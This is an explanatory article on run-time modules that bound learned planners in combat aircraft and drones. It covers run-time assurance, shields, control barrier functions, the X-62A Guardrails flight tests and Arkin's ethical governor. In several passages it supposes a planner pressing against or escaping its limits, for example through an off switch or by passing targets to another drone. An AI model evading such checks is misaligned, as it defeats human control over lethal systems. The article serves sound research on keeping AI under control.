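# Enforcing Limits on Learned Planning Agents in Combat at Run Time

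## Learned planners, bounding modules and rules of engagement

A learned planner is a computer system that chooses actions using a policy, a mapping from situations to actions that is learned in training rather than written by a programmer. Armed forces and their suppliers have begun to use such planners in fighter aircraft and to direct groups of drones. Because nobody can fully interpret the policy, engineers have looked for ways to limit the planner's actions from outside during a mission. One way is to put a separate component, a bounding module, between the planner and the controls or weapons. The module checks each proposed action and passes, changes or blocks it. In combat, the limits include the rules of engagement, which are a military authority's orders on when, where and how its forces may fight, and the underlying law of armed conflict.

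The subject has become practical, at least in the United States. *AI JOE* (Knight, 2026) quotes the Department of War's announcement that it would use AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memorandum of 30 November 2026 sets a deadline of October 2027 for the new command to begin operating.

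Learning and autonomy are separate properties. The US government defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and a United Nations expert group agreed on similar wording for lethal systems in 2026. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) points out that this definition covers missile interceptors and even landmines, which have existed for decades and need no learning. Conversely, a learned planner can fly an aircraft while a person decides whether to fire. The problem of bounding a learned planner therefore arises whether or not the whole weapon meets the definition.

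### Learned and scripted planners

A scripted planner follows if-then rules that an engineer wrote, such as flying home if fuel falls below a set level or reporting a vehicle if it enters a defined area. Another engineer can read the script and work out what the system will do in each case. The script may well be wrong, but a reviewer can find its mistakes by reading it.

Training works from the other end. In reinforcement learning, the usual method for air-combat planners, the designers write down a reward r for each moment of a simulated fight, for instance a large positive number for destroying the opponent and a large negative one for being shot down. The policy has adjustable parameters θ, and training runs the simulation over and over, changing θ so as to raise the expected total

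J(θ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The formula scores outcomes, and the behaviour that achieves them is whatever the search happens to find.

The simulated world in which a planner trains can be simple. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) simulates dogfights in which the planner's input is a vector of numbers between −1 and 1. Cannon fire is modelled as a zone 3.5 km long and 8 degrees wide. An aircraft inside it has an 80 per cent chance of being destroyed at each simulation step, and so a 4 per cent chance of surviving two steps. The designers left out missiles because long-range guided weapons would defeat the purpose of a close-range exercise. The flight dynamics, however, are realistic. If such a simulation contains no borders or airliners,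 or attaches no penalty to them, nothing in training pushes the policy to avoid them. Designers can add penalties for breaking a rule, but a penalty is only one term in the total reward, and a large enough reward elsewhere can outweigh it.

Training produces a long list of numbers that determine how the policy responds to any input. An engineer can test the policy in as many situations as time allows, but nobody can translate the numbers into a statement like "never fires near a hospital" and check that it holds in every situation.

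Learned planners have already flown real aircraft. Edwards Air Force Base reports that machine-learning agents have flown the US Air Force's X-62A, a modified F-16, in dogfights against crewed F-16s. Two newer systems show how much learned planners can differ.

Helsing (2025) trained Centaur, an air-combat agent, by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which the agent fights versions of itself. Centaur took control of a Gripen E fighter over the Baltic Sea on 28 May and 3 June 2025. Using the aircraft's own sensor inputs, it manoeuvred beyond visual range against a second, human-flown Gripen and gave fire commands to the pilot. A safety pilot could take back control at any time.

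Scout AI (2026) built Fury, a mission planner, on the kind of model used in chatbots. Fury turns a commander's objective, given in ordinary language, into a plan, submits the plan for approval, and then directs a ground vehicle and several drones. TechSpot reports that in a test in central California, a model with more than 100 billion parameters sent tasks to models with about 10 billion parameters on the vehicles, and a drone destroyed an unarmed truck.

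A planner like Fury receives its orders as language, which creates a difficulty that a dogfighting policy does not have. In work covered by Defense One (2026), researchers observe that an agentic system can misinterpret an instruction, whereas a drone following waypoints cannot. The agentic system may also fail to act on a correction without its operators noticing.

### One decision, from sensor to weapon

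Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describe a case that involves every stage of the chain. A drone flies a set path with authority to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside kill zones that its commanders marked out beforehand. In the second zone it finds an enemy convoy. A regional hospital is a short distance to the west, an apartment building that may be full of people is to the north, and a lone taxi is parked to the south.

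The decision starts with camera images, radar echoes and a position from the navigation system. Classification then turns these signals into statements, such as "enemy vehicles at these coordinates", usually with a probability. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, on drones of the kind already flying in Ukraine, a vision model on a cheap onboard computer often makes this judgement in a split second, while the rest of the computation happens in the cloud.

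The planner takes the labelled scene, the mission and the state of the aircraft, and proposes an action, such as turning to a particular heading or releasing a particular weapon at a particular point. The bounding module checks the proposal before the aircraft acts on it. If the module passes it, the command goes to the actuators that steer the aircraft or to the circuit that releases the weapon. If the module blocks it, the system needs a fallback action, because an aircraft cannot stop in the air. The fallback might be to turn away, hold fire or hand the decision to a person.

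The human supervisor's place in this chain varies between systems. Fury's commander approves a plan before it starts. Centaur's pilot received fire commands during the fight. With the Bumblebee, a drone used in Ukraine, a person selects the target and the drone can carry out the rest of the attack on its own, according to Transformer. The phrase "human in the loop" covers all of these, so it is a poor guide to what the person decided. TechSpot reported that Fury's strike took place without real-time human intervention, whereas Scout AI describes a human operator in the loop for supervision. Both descriptions could fit a person who approved the plan and then watched.

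A bounding module can also be placed at different points, and its position determines what it can check. Next to the flight controls, it receives steering and throttle commands and the measured position and speed. These signals are enough to keep an aircraft above a minimum height or outside a boundary, but not to distinguish a convoy from a hospital. At the weapon release, it can receive a request to fire with the target's coordinates and label, and compare these with a map and a list of forbidden targets. However, the label comes from the classifier, so if the classifier mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier, the module checks the wrong label.

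A module placed between a mission planner and its vehicles receives whole instructions. Fury sends each vehicle structured messages in that vehicle's own command format and leaves the flight controllers unchanged, so a module can inspect those messages. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) presents a module built for this position. It records each event's time, actor, type, software tool, request details and labels. Because it does this outside the planner, the record of the agent's requests stays accurate even if an attacker has diverted the agent's planning. The module first tries each request on a copy of its world model, and only requests that pass take effect.

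The sequence of events and actions that such a monitor observes is called a trace, and some violations show up only in the trace. In one scenario from Kekatos and colleagues, an agent that arranges medical evacuations obtains the protective medical marking for an aircraft and plans a route across the front line. It then amends the cargo manifest, where the cargo field looks harmless but the free-text note mentions ammunition, and sends the aircraft across. Each request is admissible alone, but together they put ammunition under a medical emblem, and a module that kept no record of the earlier steps would allow the crossing. The agents in this work do staff tasks, with no model between a sensor and an actuator, so the design offers little evidence of how a module would perform at a missile's release.

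Even with the full trace, Kekatos and colleagues' module cannot determine whether anyone intended to deceive the enemy, so it blocks the crossing on the objective facts alone. The same limit applies to any module that works from outputs, because the proposed action and scene description it receives may not reveal the policy's goal.

### Rules of engagement and the law behind them

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs conduct in war. States make it through treaties and customary practice, and it binds states and individuals. According to Arkin and colleagues, 196 states back the 1949 Geneva Conventions, its best-known treaties.

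Rules of engagement come from within a state's own chain of command. In the United States, the Secretary of Defense approves a standing set and may issue supplements for a region or mission, according to the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a reference work for military lawyers. Subordinate commanders may add their own, but must notify the Secretary if they tighten rules that the Secretary approved. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), a set of model rules for use by any country, notes that some nations treat rules of engagement as lawful commands and others as guidance.

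Rules of engagement may be stricter than the law but never looser. A government might put a lawful target off limits for fear of world opinion, or withhold a weapon to avoid escalation. Some nations also accept less harm to civilians than the law allows. A module that enforces both the law and the rules of engagement therefore has legal limits that no commander can change and, within them, stricter limits that commanders may adjust often as the mission and the threat change.

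Anyone encoding these orders must also decide how to treat actions the orders don't mention. In the scheme of Cole and colleagues, a commander who finds no rule on a measure must assume that there is no authority for it, except in self-defence. The US standing rules mostly presume the opposite. Commanders may generally use any available weapon or tactic unless a supplement restricts it, although some weapons and tactics need a senior authority's approval first. A module based on the first scheme could therefore reject an unlisted action that a module based on the US rules allows, even if both encode their rules correctly.

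Outsiders can seldom check such an encoding against real orders, and model rules are the nearest public substitute. The Nautilus Institute's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* explains that most governments keep their detailed rules secret because an enemy could exploit known restraints.

Three principles of the law recur in rules of engagement, and Cole and colleagues briefly define each. Distinction requires forces to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct operations only against combatants and military objectives. It also protects people who are out of the fight because they have surrendered or are wounded. In the convoy case, applying distinction means checking whether the vehicles really are enemy military vehicles.

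Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Here that means weighing the expected harm to people in the hospital and the apartment building against the military value of destroying the convoy. This rule is easily confused with proportionality in self-defence, which means using no more force than the defence requires. Arkin and colleagues describe the principle as avoiding more force than the military objective needs. A module built on that description would apply the wrong test, because it leaves out the comparison with civilian harm.

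The principle of precautions requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians. Under Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, they must take feasible steps to verify the target, choose means and methods that reduce civilian harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off an attack if the target turns out not to be military. For the drone, the obvious precaution is to wait and see whether the convoy drives clear of the hospital before it leaves the kill zone.

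Four sample rules, adapted from the menu in Cole and colleagues, illustrate these ideas. The original wording leaves blanks for distances, places and means of identification, so the details here are only examples.

- Zone limit: do not enter the closed area, and do not come within 5 km of its border.
- Positive-identification rule: do not fire at a target until visual means and at least one other approved means, such as thermal imaging or analysis of its flight path, have identified it as hostile.
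- Protected-site rule: do not attack a hospital or any other place on the protected list.
- Self-defence rule: the unit may use force, up to and including deadly force, against an attack or an imminent attack, but no more than its defence requires.

Unlike the other rules, the self-defence rule grants a permission, and it can conflict with them. Under the US rules, limits that a commander sets for a mission never remove the unit's right to defend itself, and Cole and colleagues list self-defence among the possible exceptions to a ban on entering an area. The rule also depends on judging whether a threat is imminent. The *Operational Law Handbook* ties that judgement to all the facts and circumstances known at the time, and adds that imminent need not mean immediate. It is not obvious how far any of this applies to an uncrewed aircraft. Cole and colleagues put the protection of property, where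 no life is at risk, under a separate heading, so whoever writes the module's rules would have to decide which heading applies.

There are four views on how far a bounding module can hold a learned planner to rules of engagement. One is that a module can bound any planner, however it learned its policy. The roboticist Ronald Arkin goes further and argues that a module can enforce the law of war. A third view is that people must make the judgements about force. US Directive 3000.09 reflects a similar concern in its call for "appropriate levels of human judgment". The fourth is that the planner itself must be sound. The disagreement is about which rules a module can enforce, whether it has the facts those rules depend on, whether its guarantee still holds when the planner's aims are unknown, what is lost when it refuses an action, and who may change the limits.

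## The case that a separate module can bound any planner

Engineers who work on run-time assurance, the checking of a controller's commands while the vehicle is operating, argue that they can limit a learned planner without understanding it. If a bounding module keeps an aircraft within a limit whatever command arrives, the limit holds whether the planner is well trained, badly trained or corrupted by an enemy. In *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance* (Castrejon, 2023), Mark Mote, a co-founder of the start-up Pytheia, says that engineers can wrap an unsafe system in something that guarantees safety and "know nothing about what's actually at the core".

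Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) argue in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that an assured module guarantees safety for all time "regardless of the chosen primary controller", their term for whatever normally flies the vehicle, whether a person or a neural network. The proof covers only the module and the vehicle, so it gets no harder as the planner grows more complex, and engineers can retrain the planner without repeating it. The alternative is to test the planner until the evidence is good enough. Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Bridging the Gap* that this would take hundreds of billions of hours for a neural controller.

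The argument depends on the distinction between not having broken a limit and still being able to avoid breaking it. A car travelling at speed v with maximum braking a needs v²/2a to stop. At 100 miles per hour, with braking of 8 m/s², that is about 125 metres. A car two feet from a wall at that speed has not yet hit it, but no driver or computer can prevent the collision.

Hobbs and colleagues call the states in which the vehicle breaks no limit the constraint set. The safe set is a smaller region inside it. From any state in the safe set, the vehicle can steer and brake so that it stays within its limits forever. For the car, the safe set contains every combination of distance d and speed v with d ≥ v²/2a. Mathematicians call such a region invariant because a vehicle that starts inside it and steers and brakes in this way never leaves.

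The guarantee then follows by induction. Suppose the aircraft is in the safe set now. The module passes the planner's command only if the next state will also be in the safe set, and otherwise sends a different command that keeps the aircraft there. The aircraft is therefore still in the safe set one step later, and the same reasoning applies to every step after that. The proof does not depend on how the planner chooses its commands.

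### Switching to a backup controller

The oldest design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. It pairs a complicated, high-performance controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. Crenshaw (2008), who wrote a dissertation under Sha, says the combined system keeps the safety of the simple controller and gains the features of the complicated one. The important conclusion for learned planners, drawn in *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016), is that the complicated controller needs no formal verification or certification.

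In each control cycle the module does the following.

1. It receives the planner's command and the measured state of the aircraft.
2. It uses a model of the aircraft to predict the state one step later.
3. It checks whether that predicted state is in the safe set.
4. If so, it passes the command. If not, it sends the backup controller's command.

Engineers can do this check in two ways. For a simple vehicle, they can work out the safe set in advance and store it as a formula, like the one for the car. This is often impractical for an aircraft, which has many interacting variables, so the module can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the predicted state. It checks whether the manoeuvre stays within the limits and ends somewhere known to be safe, such as a holding circle over open ground. The simulation takes more computing in flight, and its forecast becomes less reliable as the manoeuvre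 gets longer.

The module needs to simulate the backup. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, show with counterexamples that the popular rule of switching only when the planner's predicted path breaks a limit does not guarantee safety. By the time the module hands over control, inertia and delay may have left the backup unable to recover. Switching at the edge of the region from which the backup can recover prevents this, but it also stops the planner in some situations where continuing would have done no harm.

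The best operational evidence comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force has fitted to F-16s since 2014. Its only recovery manoeuvre on the F-16 is to roll the wings level and pull up at 5 g. The system continuously predicts the path of this recovery and compares it with a stored terrain map. It takes over when the predicted path, plus a buffer, touches the ground.

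In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in under ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the jet level and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Castrejon credits the system with saving 13 lives and 12 aircraft by June 2023.

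Hobbs and colleagues report that its design requirements were, in order of priority, "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions", and that this order proved critical to pilots' acceptance. To find out what counts as interference, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive at the ground and recover when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers chose a margin of 1.5 seconds. If the system activates with less time than that to spare, an alert pilot would already have acted, so the activation isn't a nuisance. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

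Auto GCAS supports the claim that a module can protect an aircraft without a model of whoever is flying it, since it protects F-16s flown by pilots whose decision-making nobody has verified. But pilots want to avoid the ground and almost always do so without help, so the module has rarely had to restrain a controller that keeps pushing against the limit. The ground is also unusually easy to avoid because it doesn't move and the aircraft carries a map of it.

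### Shields

A mission planner chooses among separate actions, such as which waypoint to visit next, and the limits on it often concern sequences of events. In these cases, researchers compute a shield from a formal specification. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2019) does this for a surveillance drone that must, for example, leave a restricted zone within two time steps and may not visit the path of a possible adversary more than once in any three steps.

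The designer first turns each rule into an automaton, a small machine that keeps just enough information about the trace to determine whether the rule has been broken. For the restricted zone, the automaton needs four states: outside, one step inside, two steps inside, and error. Once in the error state, the automaton stays there, because leaving the zone later does not undo the violation.

The next stage combines the automaton with a map of the possible moves and treats the result as a game between the drone and its environment, which is everything the drone does not control. The designer assumes that the environment does the worst it can. An algorithm works backwards from the error state and marks every situation from which the environment can force an error. It then marks every situation from which the environment can force the drone into a marked one, continuing until it finds no more.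 In the remaining situations, the drone may take only actions that avoid every marked situation whatever the environment does.

A row of five cells is enough to show how the method works. Cells 1 to 5 run from west to east, and cells 3, 4 and 5 form the restricted zone. At each step the drone can stay where it is or move one cell west or east. It may spend at most two consecutive steps inside the zone. The table gives the moves the shield permits in still air and in a headwind that can cancel one westward move but never two consecutive ones.

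| Drone's situation | Permitted in still air | Permitted with the headwind |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 2, outside the zone | west, stay, east | west, stay, east |
| Cell 3, first step inside | west, stay | west |
| Cell 3, second step inside | west | west, if the wind has just cancelled a move |
| Cell 4, second step inside | none: a violation is certain | none: a violation is certain |

Flying from cell 3 to cell 4 doesn't immediately break a rule, but the shield blocks it because the drone would then need two more steps to get out and would have only one. With the headwind, staying in cell 3 is dangerous too, since the wind might cancel the drone's last chance to leave. If the wind could cancel any number of moves in a row, the shield would have to keep the drone out of the zone altogether. These calculations depend on the rule, the map and the assumptions about the wind, not on the planner.

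At run time the shield looks up the actions permitted in the current situation. If the planner's action is among them, the shield passes it; otherwise it substitutes a permitted one. Researchers call this minimal interference, and it lets the planner pursue goals that the specification leaves out.

Humphrey and colleagues found that keeping interference small over a whole mission is harder. In their example, a planner orders the drone to loiter in the restricted zone, and the shield sends it to a waypoint outside. The planner keeps issuing commands as if the drone were in the zone. Its next command names a waypoint the drone cannot reach directly, so the shield must override that too, and one correction can lead to an endless series. Humphrey and colleagues therefore designed a shield that always enforces the rules and resynchronizes the drone with the planner whenever the planner's commands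 make that possible.

Assuming the worst of the environment can also make a shield too strict to be useful. If another aircraft could appear anywhere, the only safe action might be to stay on the ground. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) describes a shield that uses probabilities instead. For each action, the shield calculates the chance of a violation within a set number of steps, and it blocks the action if that chance is too far above the lowest one available. This limits the risk of a violation, which is a weaker guarantee than ruling one out, and it depends on a good statistical model of how the other agents behave. The shield does these calculations during operation, for the situations just ahead, because the computation needed to cover every situation in advance grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

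A finished shield can be very short. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) gives one for a small quadcopter controlled by a neural network. The shield computes a reference command κ = −0.48η − 1.29ω from the quadcopter's angle η and rate of turn ω. If the network's command differs from κ by more than 0.59, the shield sends κ instead. With η at 0.5 and ω at zero, κ is −0.24, so the shield allows a command of 0.2 but replaces a command of 0.5 with −0.24. Across eight control systems, shields of this type corrected every unsafe command and intervened less often than those from an earlier method.

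An engineer can check those few lines without examining the network. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) also treats the learned policy as a black box. Its shield needs a graph of which situations can follow which, but no access to the rewards used in training. Engineers therefore have to understand the planner's environment instead of the planner itself. This suits a factory robot, but the graph would be harder to draw for a battle.

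### Safety filters and the closest safe command

With switching, the module either passes the planner's command unchanged or replaces all of it, and near a boundary the aircraft may flip rapidly between the two controllers. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter and note that it can wear out actuators. A safety filter instead makes the smallest change to the planner's command that keeps the aircraft safe.

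The designer begins with a function h(x) of the aircraft's state x that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. To keep the aircraft inside, h must never fall below zero. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, apply the usual condition to a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies as wingman to a crewed aircraft:

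dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0.

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under a given command, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. So h may fall quickly far from the edge, where α(h) is large, but may not fall at all on the edge, where α(h) is zero. If some available command always meets this condition, h is called a control barrier function. At each instant, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find, among all commands u that meet the condition, the one that minimises ‖u − u_des‖², the squared distance from the planner's desired command u_des.

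Suppose, as a simplification, that the planner directly sets the aircraft's rate of climb or descent. Let h be the height above an altitude floor and let α(h) be 0.1h per second. The aircraft may then descend each second by at most a tenth of its remaining height above the floor. At 300 feet above the floor the limit is 30 feet per second, so a commanded descent of 20 feet per second passes unchanged. At 50 feet the filter reduces the same command to the limit of 5 feet per second, and at the floor it allows no descent.

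A real aircraft cannot change its vertical speed instantly, so a usable h must account for momentum and how hard the aircraft can pull. Such a function is difficult to find for a vehicle with many state variables.

### Guardrails on the X-62A

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, get around this difficulty by simulating a backup manoeuvre, as some Simplex designs do, but they blend the backup with the incoming command instead of switching to it. They tested their module, Guardrails, on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that machine-learning agents had already flown in dogfights. They say this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

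The backup is a level turn through 180 degrees, in whichever direction is shorter. It takes the aircraft away from a boundary on the map while holding its altitude between the floor and the ceiling. Many times a second, Guardrails asks what would happen if it started the turn now. Let φ_b(θ, x) be the predicted state after θ seconds of the backup, starting from x. Let h measure the margin to the limits and h_b the margin by which the turn is complete. Over a horizon of T seconds, the module computes

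h_I(x) = min{ h_b(φ_b(T, x)), the smallest value of h(φ_b(θ, x)) for θ from 0 to T }.

So h_I is the smallest margin that the backup would leave. If h_I is zero or more, the aircraft can still turn back in time. The states where this holds make up the implicit safe set, called "implicit" because nobody writes it down as a formula. The module only tests whether the aircraft's current state belongs to the set.

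The command that reaches the aircraft is a weighted average of the desired command k_d and the backup command k_b:

k = (1 − λ)k_d + λk_b, where λ = exp(−β max(0, h_I)).

The constant β determines how early the module begins to act. Suppose β = 0.01 per foot and the pilot pushes the nose down towards an altitude floor, commanding 0.5 g, while the backup commands 1.5 g. With a margin of 300 feet, λ is about 0.05 and the blended command is 0.55 g, close to the pilot's. At 50 feet, λ is 0.61 and the blended command is 1.11 g, more than enough for level flight. At zero margin, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. The backup keeps the aircraft in the implicit safe set by construction, so the blend does too. The proof requires only mild technical conditions on how smoothly k_d varies.

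The module must also act early, because the aircraft needs room to turn. The radius of a level turn is V²/(g tan φ), where V is speed and φ is the bank angle. At 200 metres per second and 60 degrees of bank, the radius is about 2.4 km, so an aircraft flying straight at a boundary has to begin turning at least that far away. Steeper banks give tighter turns but put more load on the pilot, and a 4 g limit rules out level turns beyond about 75 degrees. A stricter load limit can therefore force the aircraft to start turning farther from the boundary.

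Singletary and colleagues flew five flights from Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024 and completed all 14 test points. A human pilot supplied the commands in every flight, including deliberate attempts to break the limits. The design also allows an AI agent to supply the commands, but none did in these tests.

- **g limits.** With the range set at 0.2 to 4 g, the pilot pulled hard on the stick and asked for far more. The measured load went over the limit by fractions of a g.
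- **Altitude.** The pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then to descend through a floor of 18,700 feet. The aircraft stayed between them, and λ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control.
- **Geofence.** The pilot flew straight at a boundary on the map. Guardrails banked the jet until it was flying parallel to the boundary, and then held it there for about 25 seconds while the pilot tried to roll towards the forbidden side.
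- **Combined limits.** In a test lasting ten minutes, the pilot attacked the geofence, the altitude floor and the g limits repeatedly. The aircraft crossed neither the geofence nor the floor, and again went slightly over in g.

The small violations occurred because the real actuators overshot the commanded value. For the g limits, Guardrails only capped the command at 4 g and used no blending. The actuators are more complicated than the designers' model, in which the aircraft's response approaches the commanded value smoothly and never overshoots it. Singletary and colleagues say a wider margin or a better actuator model would remove the problem.

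When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the jet also bobbed up and down as control passed back and forth. Near the floor, the module began to act earlier than it needed to. Making the blend more aggressive would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot with less control.

These are strong results for limits on position, such as the zone limit in the sample rules of engagement. A pilot trying to break the rules is a fair test of the mathematics, which does not depend on the pilot's intentions. But five flights is a small sample, and a policy that earned reward in training by pressing against a boundary might find errors in the model that the pilot missed in two weeks. The evidence also comes from the designers, and Singletary runs a company, 3Laws, that develops this technology for sale.

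### What the guarantee assumes

The proofs apply to any planner, whatever its purpose or training, but they depend on many assumptions about everything other than the planner.

The model of the vehicle has to be accurate enough. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, point out that provable guarantees "relate to the model and not the actual system", and the overshoots in g are a harmless example. Guardrails' model treats the jet as a point with no wind acting on it. Designers can allow for such errors by calculating with a range of possible responses instead of one, which makes the safe set smaller and the module intervene sooner.

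The module also needs accurate data on the aircraft's state. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a failed navigation unit, which could cause Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The designers therefore made the system check its inputs and stay inactive if it finds a fault in a supporting subsystem. That is sensible with a pilot aboard, but on an uncrewed aircraft an inactive module leaves the planner with no limits. Position is also easier to measure than a target's identity.

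A backup has to work from every state the module permits, and the aircraft has to start in one of those states. This is harder with several limits. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft about to both hit the ground and cross a geofence. If separate modules handle the two dangers and the more urgent danger takes priority, the aircraft may avoid the ground by flying through the fence. A single module that considers both could find a better manoeuvre, but it takes more time and money to build. Auto GCAS and Guardrails both have a manoeuvre that leaves the aircraft somewhere safe, but a combat aircraft under attack may have no such manoeuvre.

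Finally, the module must control every channel through which the planner can act. Guardrails adjusted two commands, the roll rate and the load factor. It did not control airspeed, and the jet lost speed rapidly in some tests, so Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack. A mission planner has many more channels. It may send instructions to several vehicles, call software tools and write messages to its operators. Even a perfect geofence on one drone does not stop the planner from passing a target's coordinates to another drone.

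Pilots trusted Auto GCAS more because they could turn it off, but the off switch is also a channel through which a planner could escape its limits entirely. Rowanhill and colleagues' definition of a safe command applies only while the vehicle stays under "uninterrupted control" of the planner and module together, so the guarantee ends if someone removes the module. A planner that trained behind a filter may also have learned to depend on it.

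In test flying, engineers do not rely on one module to meet all these conditions. In the wingman test that Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues plan, the filter sits inside a second set of automatic limits, which switch off the experimental controller if the aircraft leaves a restricted part of its flight envelope. A safety pilot can take over at any time.

### Standards and certification

Aviation authorities have begun to accept the reasoning behind these modules, with qualifications. The first version of standard F3269, the standards organisation ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), helps applicants show a civil aviation authority that a module keeps an unmanned aircraft with complex software acceptably safe. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies the standard to machine learning.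 The company writes that the learned component "may still contain surprises", but that the architecture prevents them from affecting safety.

The revised version, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), drops "unmanned" from its title. It presents run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, the usual practice of showing that software is correct before it flies. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, including engineers from the US Federal Aviation Administration, Boeing and the German Aerospace Center, explain the reasons for the revision.

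The components of the module must themselves meet whatever level of design assurance a safety assessment requires, according to the scope printed in the AI Standards Hub's entry for the standard (2021). The planner can therefore be opaque, but not the monitor, the backup or the logic that chooses between them. F3269 also concerns safe flight, so compliance with it does not show whether an aircraft attacks lawful targets.

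US military aircraft have to meet a different set of criteria, in the handbook MIL-HDBK-516C. It was written on the assumption that engineers could verify a control function directly, which is impractical for a neural network. Rowanhill and colleagues examined how a network behind a safety filter would fare under the two most relevant sections. The traditional argument is that the aircraft is safe because of verified properties of the controller and the vehicle. With a filter, the argument needs a simpler set of properties for the controller and the vehicle, plus verified properties of the filter.

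They found two criteria that a complex network could not easily meet by the usual methods. Criterion 15.2.3 requires a plan for verifying all the system's functions, and they conclude that an argument based on the filter can satisfy it. Criterion 14.3.3 requires an evaluation of the software to eliminate its contribution to hazards. The filter satisfies this criterion only in part, because it covers only the hazards that its constraints prevent.

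The study still calls for extensive evidence. To show that the filter's barrier functions are correct, a developer would need an authority's approval of each constraint, models of the vehicle and of disturbances such as wind, known control delays, a checked mathematical derivation and an analysis of unusual cases. The study covers an abstract design, so no actual aircraft has gained approval based on it.

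The claim that a planner constrained by a separate module needs no certification is therefore too strong. Hobbs and colleagues write that run-time assurance should add to confidence in the primary controller and cannot replace that confidence. Engineers can certify, without examining the planner's network, that a geofence will stop it from flying the aircraft across the border. But they still need evidence about the planner for any hazard that the module has no constraint against.

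## The case that such a module can enforce the law of war: Arkin's ethical governor

The modules described so far keep an aircraft from hitting the ground, crossing a border or exceeding a load limit. Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, applied the same kind of module to weapons. It suppresses any lethal action the planner proposes unless encoded law and rules of engagement permit it. Arkin named it the ethical governor, after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines running within safe bounds. *Machine Ethics*, a survey of research on moral behaviour in machines, credits Arkin with the earliest practical proposal of this type.

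### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

Arkin's argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* starts with how people behave in war. It relies on a 2006 US Surgeon General's Office survey of soldiers and Marines deployed to Iraq. About 10 per cent admitted mistreating non-combatants. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels.

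Arkin concludes that normal people cannot be expected to obey the law under such conditions, even with training. A robot need not feel fear or anger, or protect itself, so when it is unsure of a target it can hold fire or take a risk to get a better look, where a frightened soldier might shoot first. Arkin adds that people under stress tend to fit new information to what they already believe, which may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots could avoid that error, combine more sensor data, and report violations by the soldiers around them. Arkin expects them to do better than people, though not to be perfect.

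The survey supports part of this by linking anger to mistreatment, but it defined mistreatment as needlessly damaging property or hitting or kicking someone, so it doesn't measure how many unlawful killings anger causes. Arkin also lists reasons for killing civilians that have little to do with panic, such as punishing a population or gaining a strategic advantage. Commanders can choose these policies calmly, and they would also approve the governor's rules.

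Arkin's point about self-preservation depends on how engineers build the planner. The air-combat planners described earlier lose reward when an opponent shoots them down, so their training encourages something like the drive Arkin wants to leave out.

### The constraint record

Arkin's team built a prototype in 2009 in MissionLab, a program for specifying and simulating robot missions. The prototype stores each rule as a constraint, a record with a fixed set of fields. The rule on cultural property looks like this:

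| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Active | Yes |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | No attacks on cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
| Logical form | Target discriminated AND target within proximity of a cultural landmark |

Another field gives the rule's class, such as proportionality or military necessity, which the software uses only to sort the rules. The descriptions are for people to read. The governor evaluates the logical form, and the prohibition applies if that form is true of the current situation.

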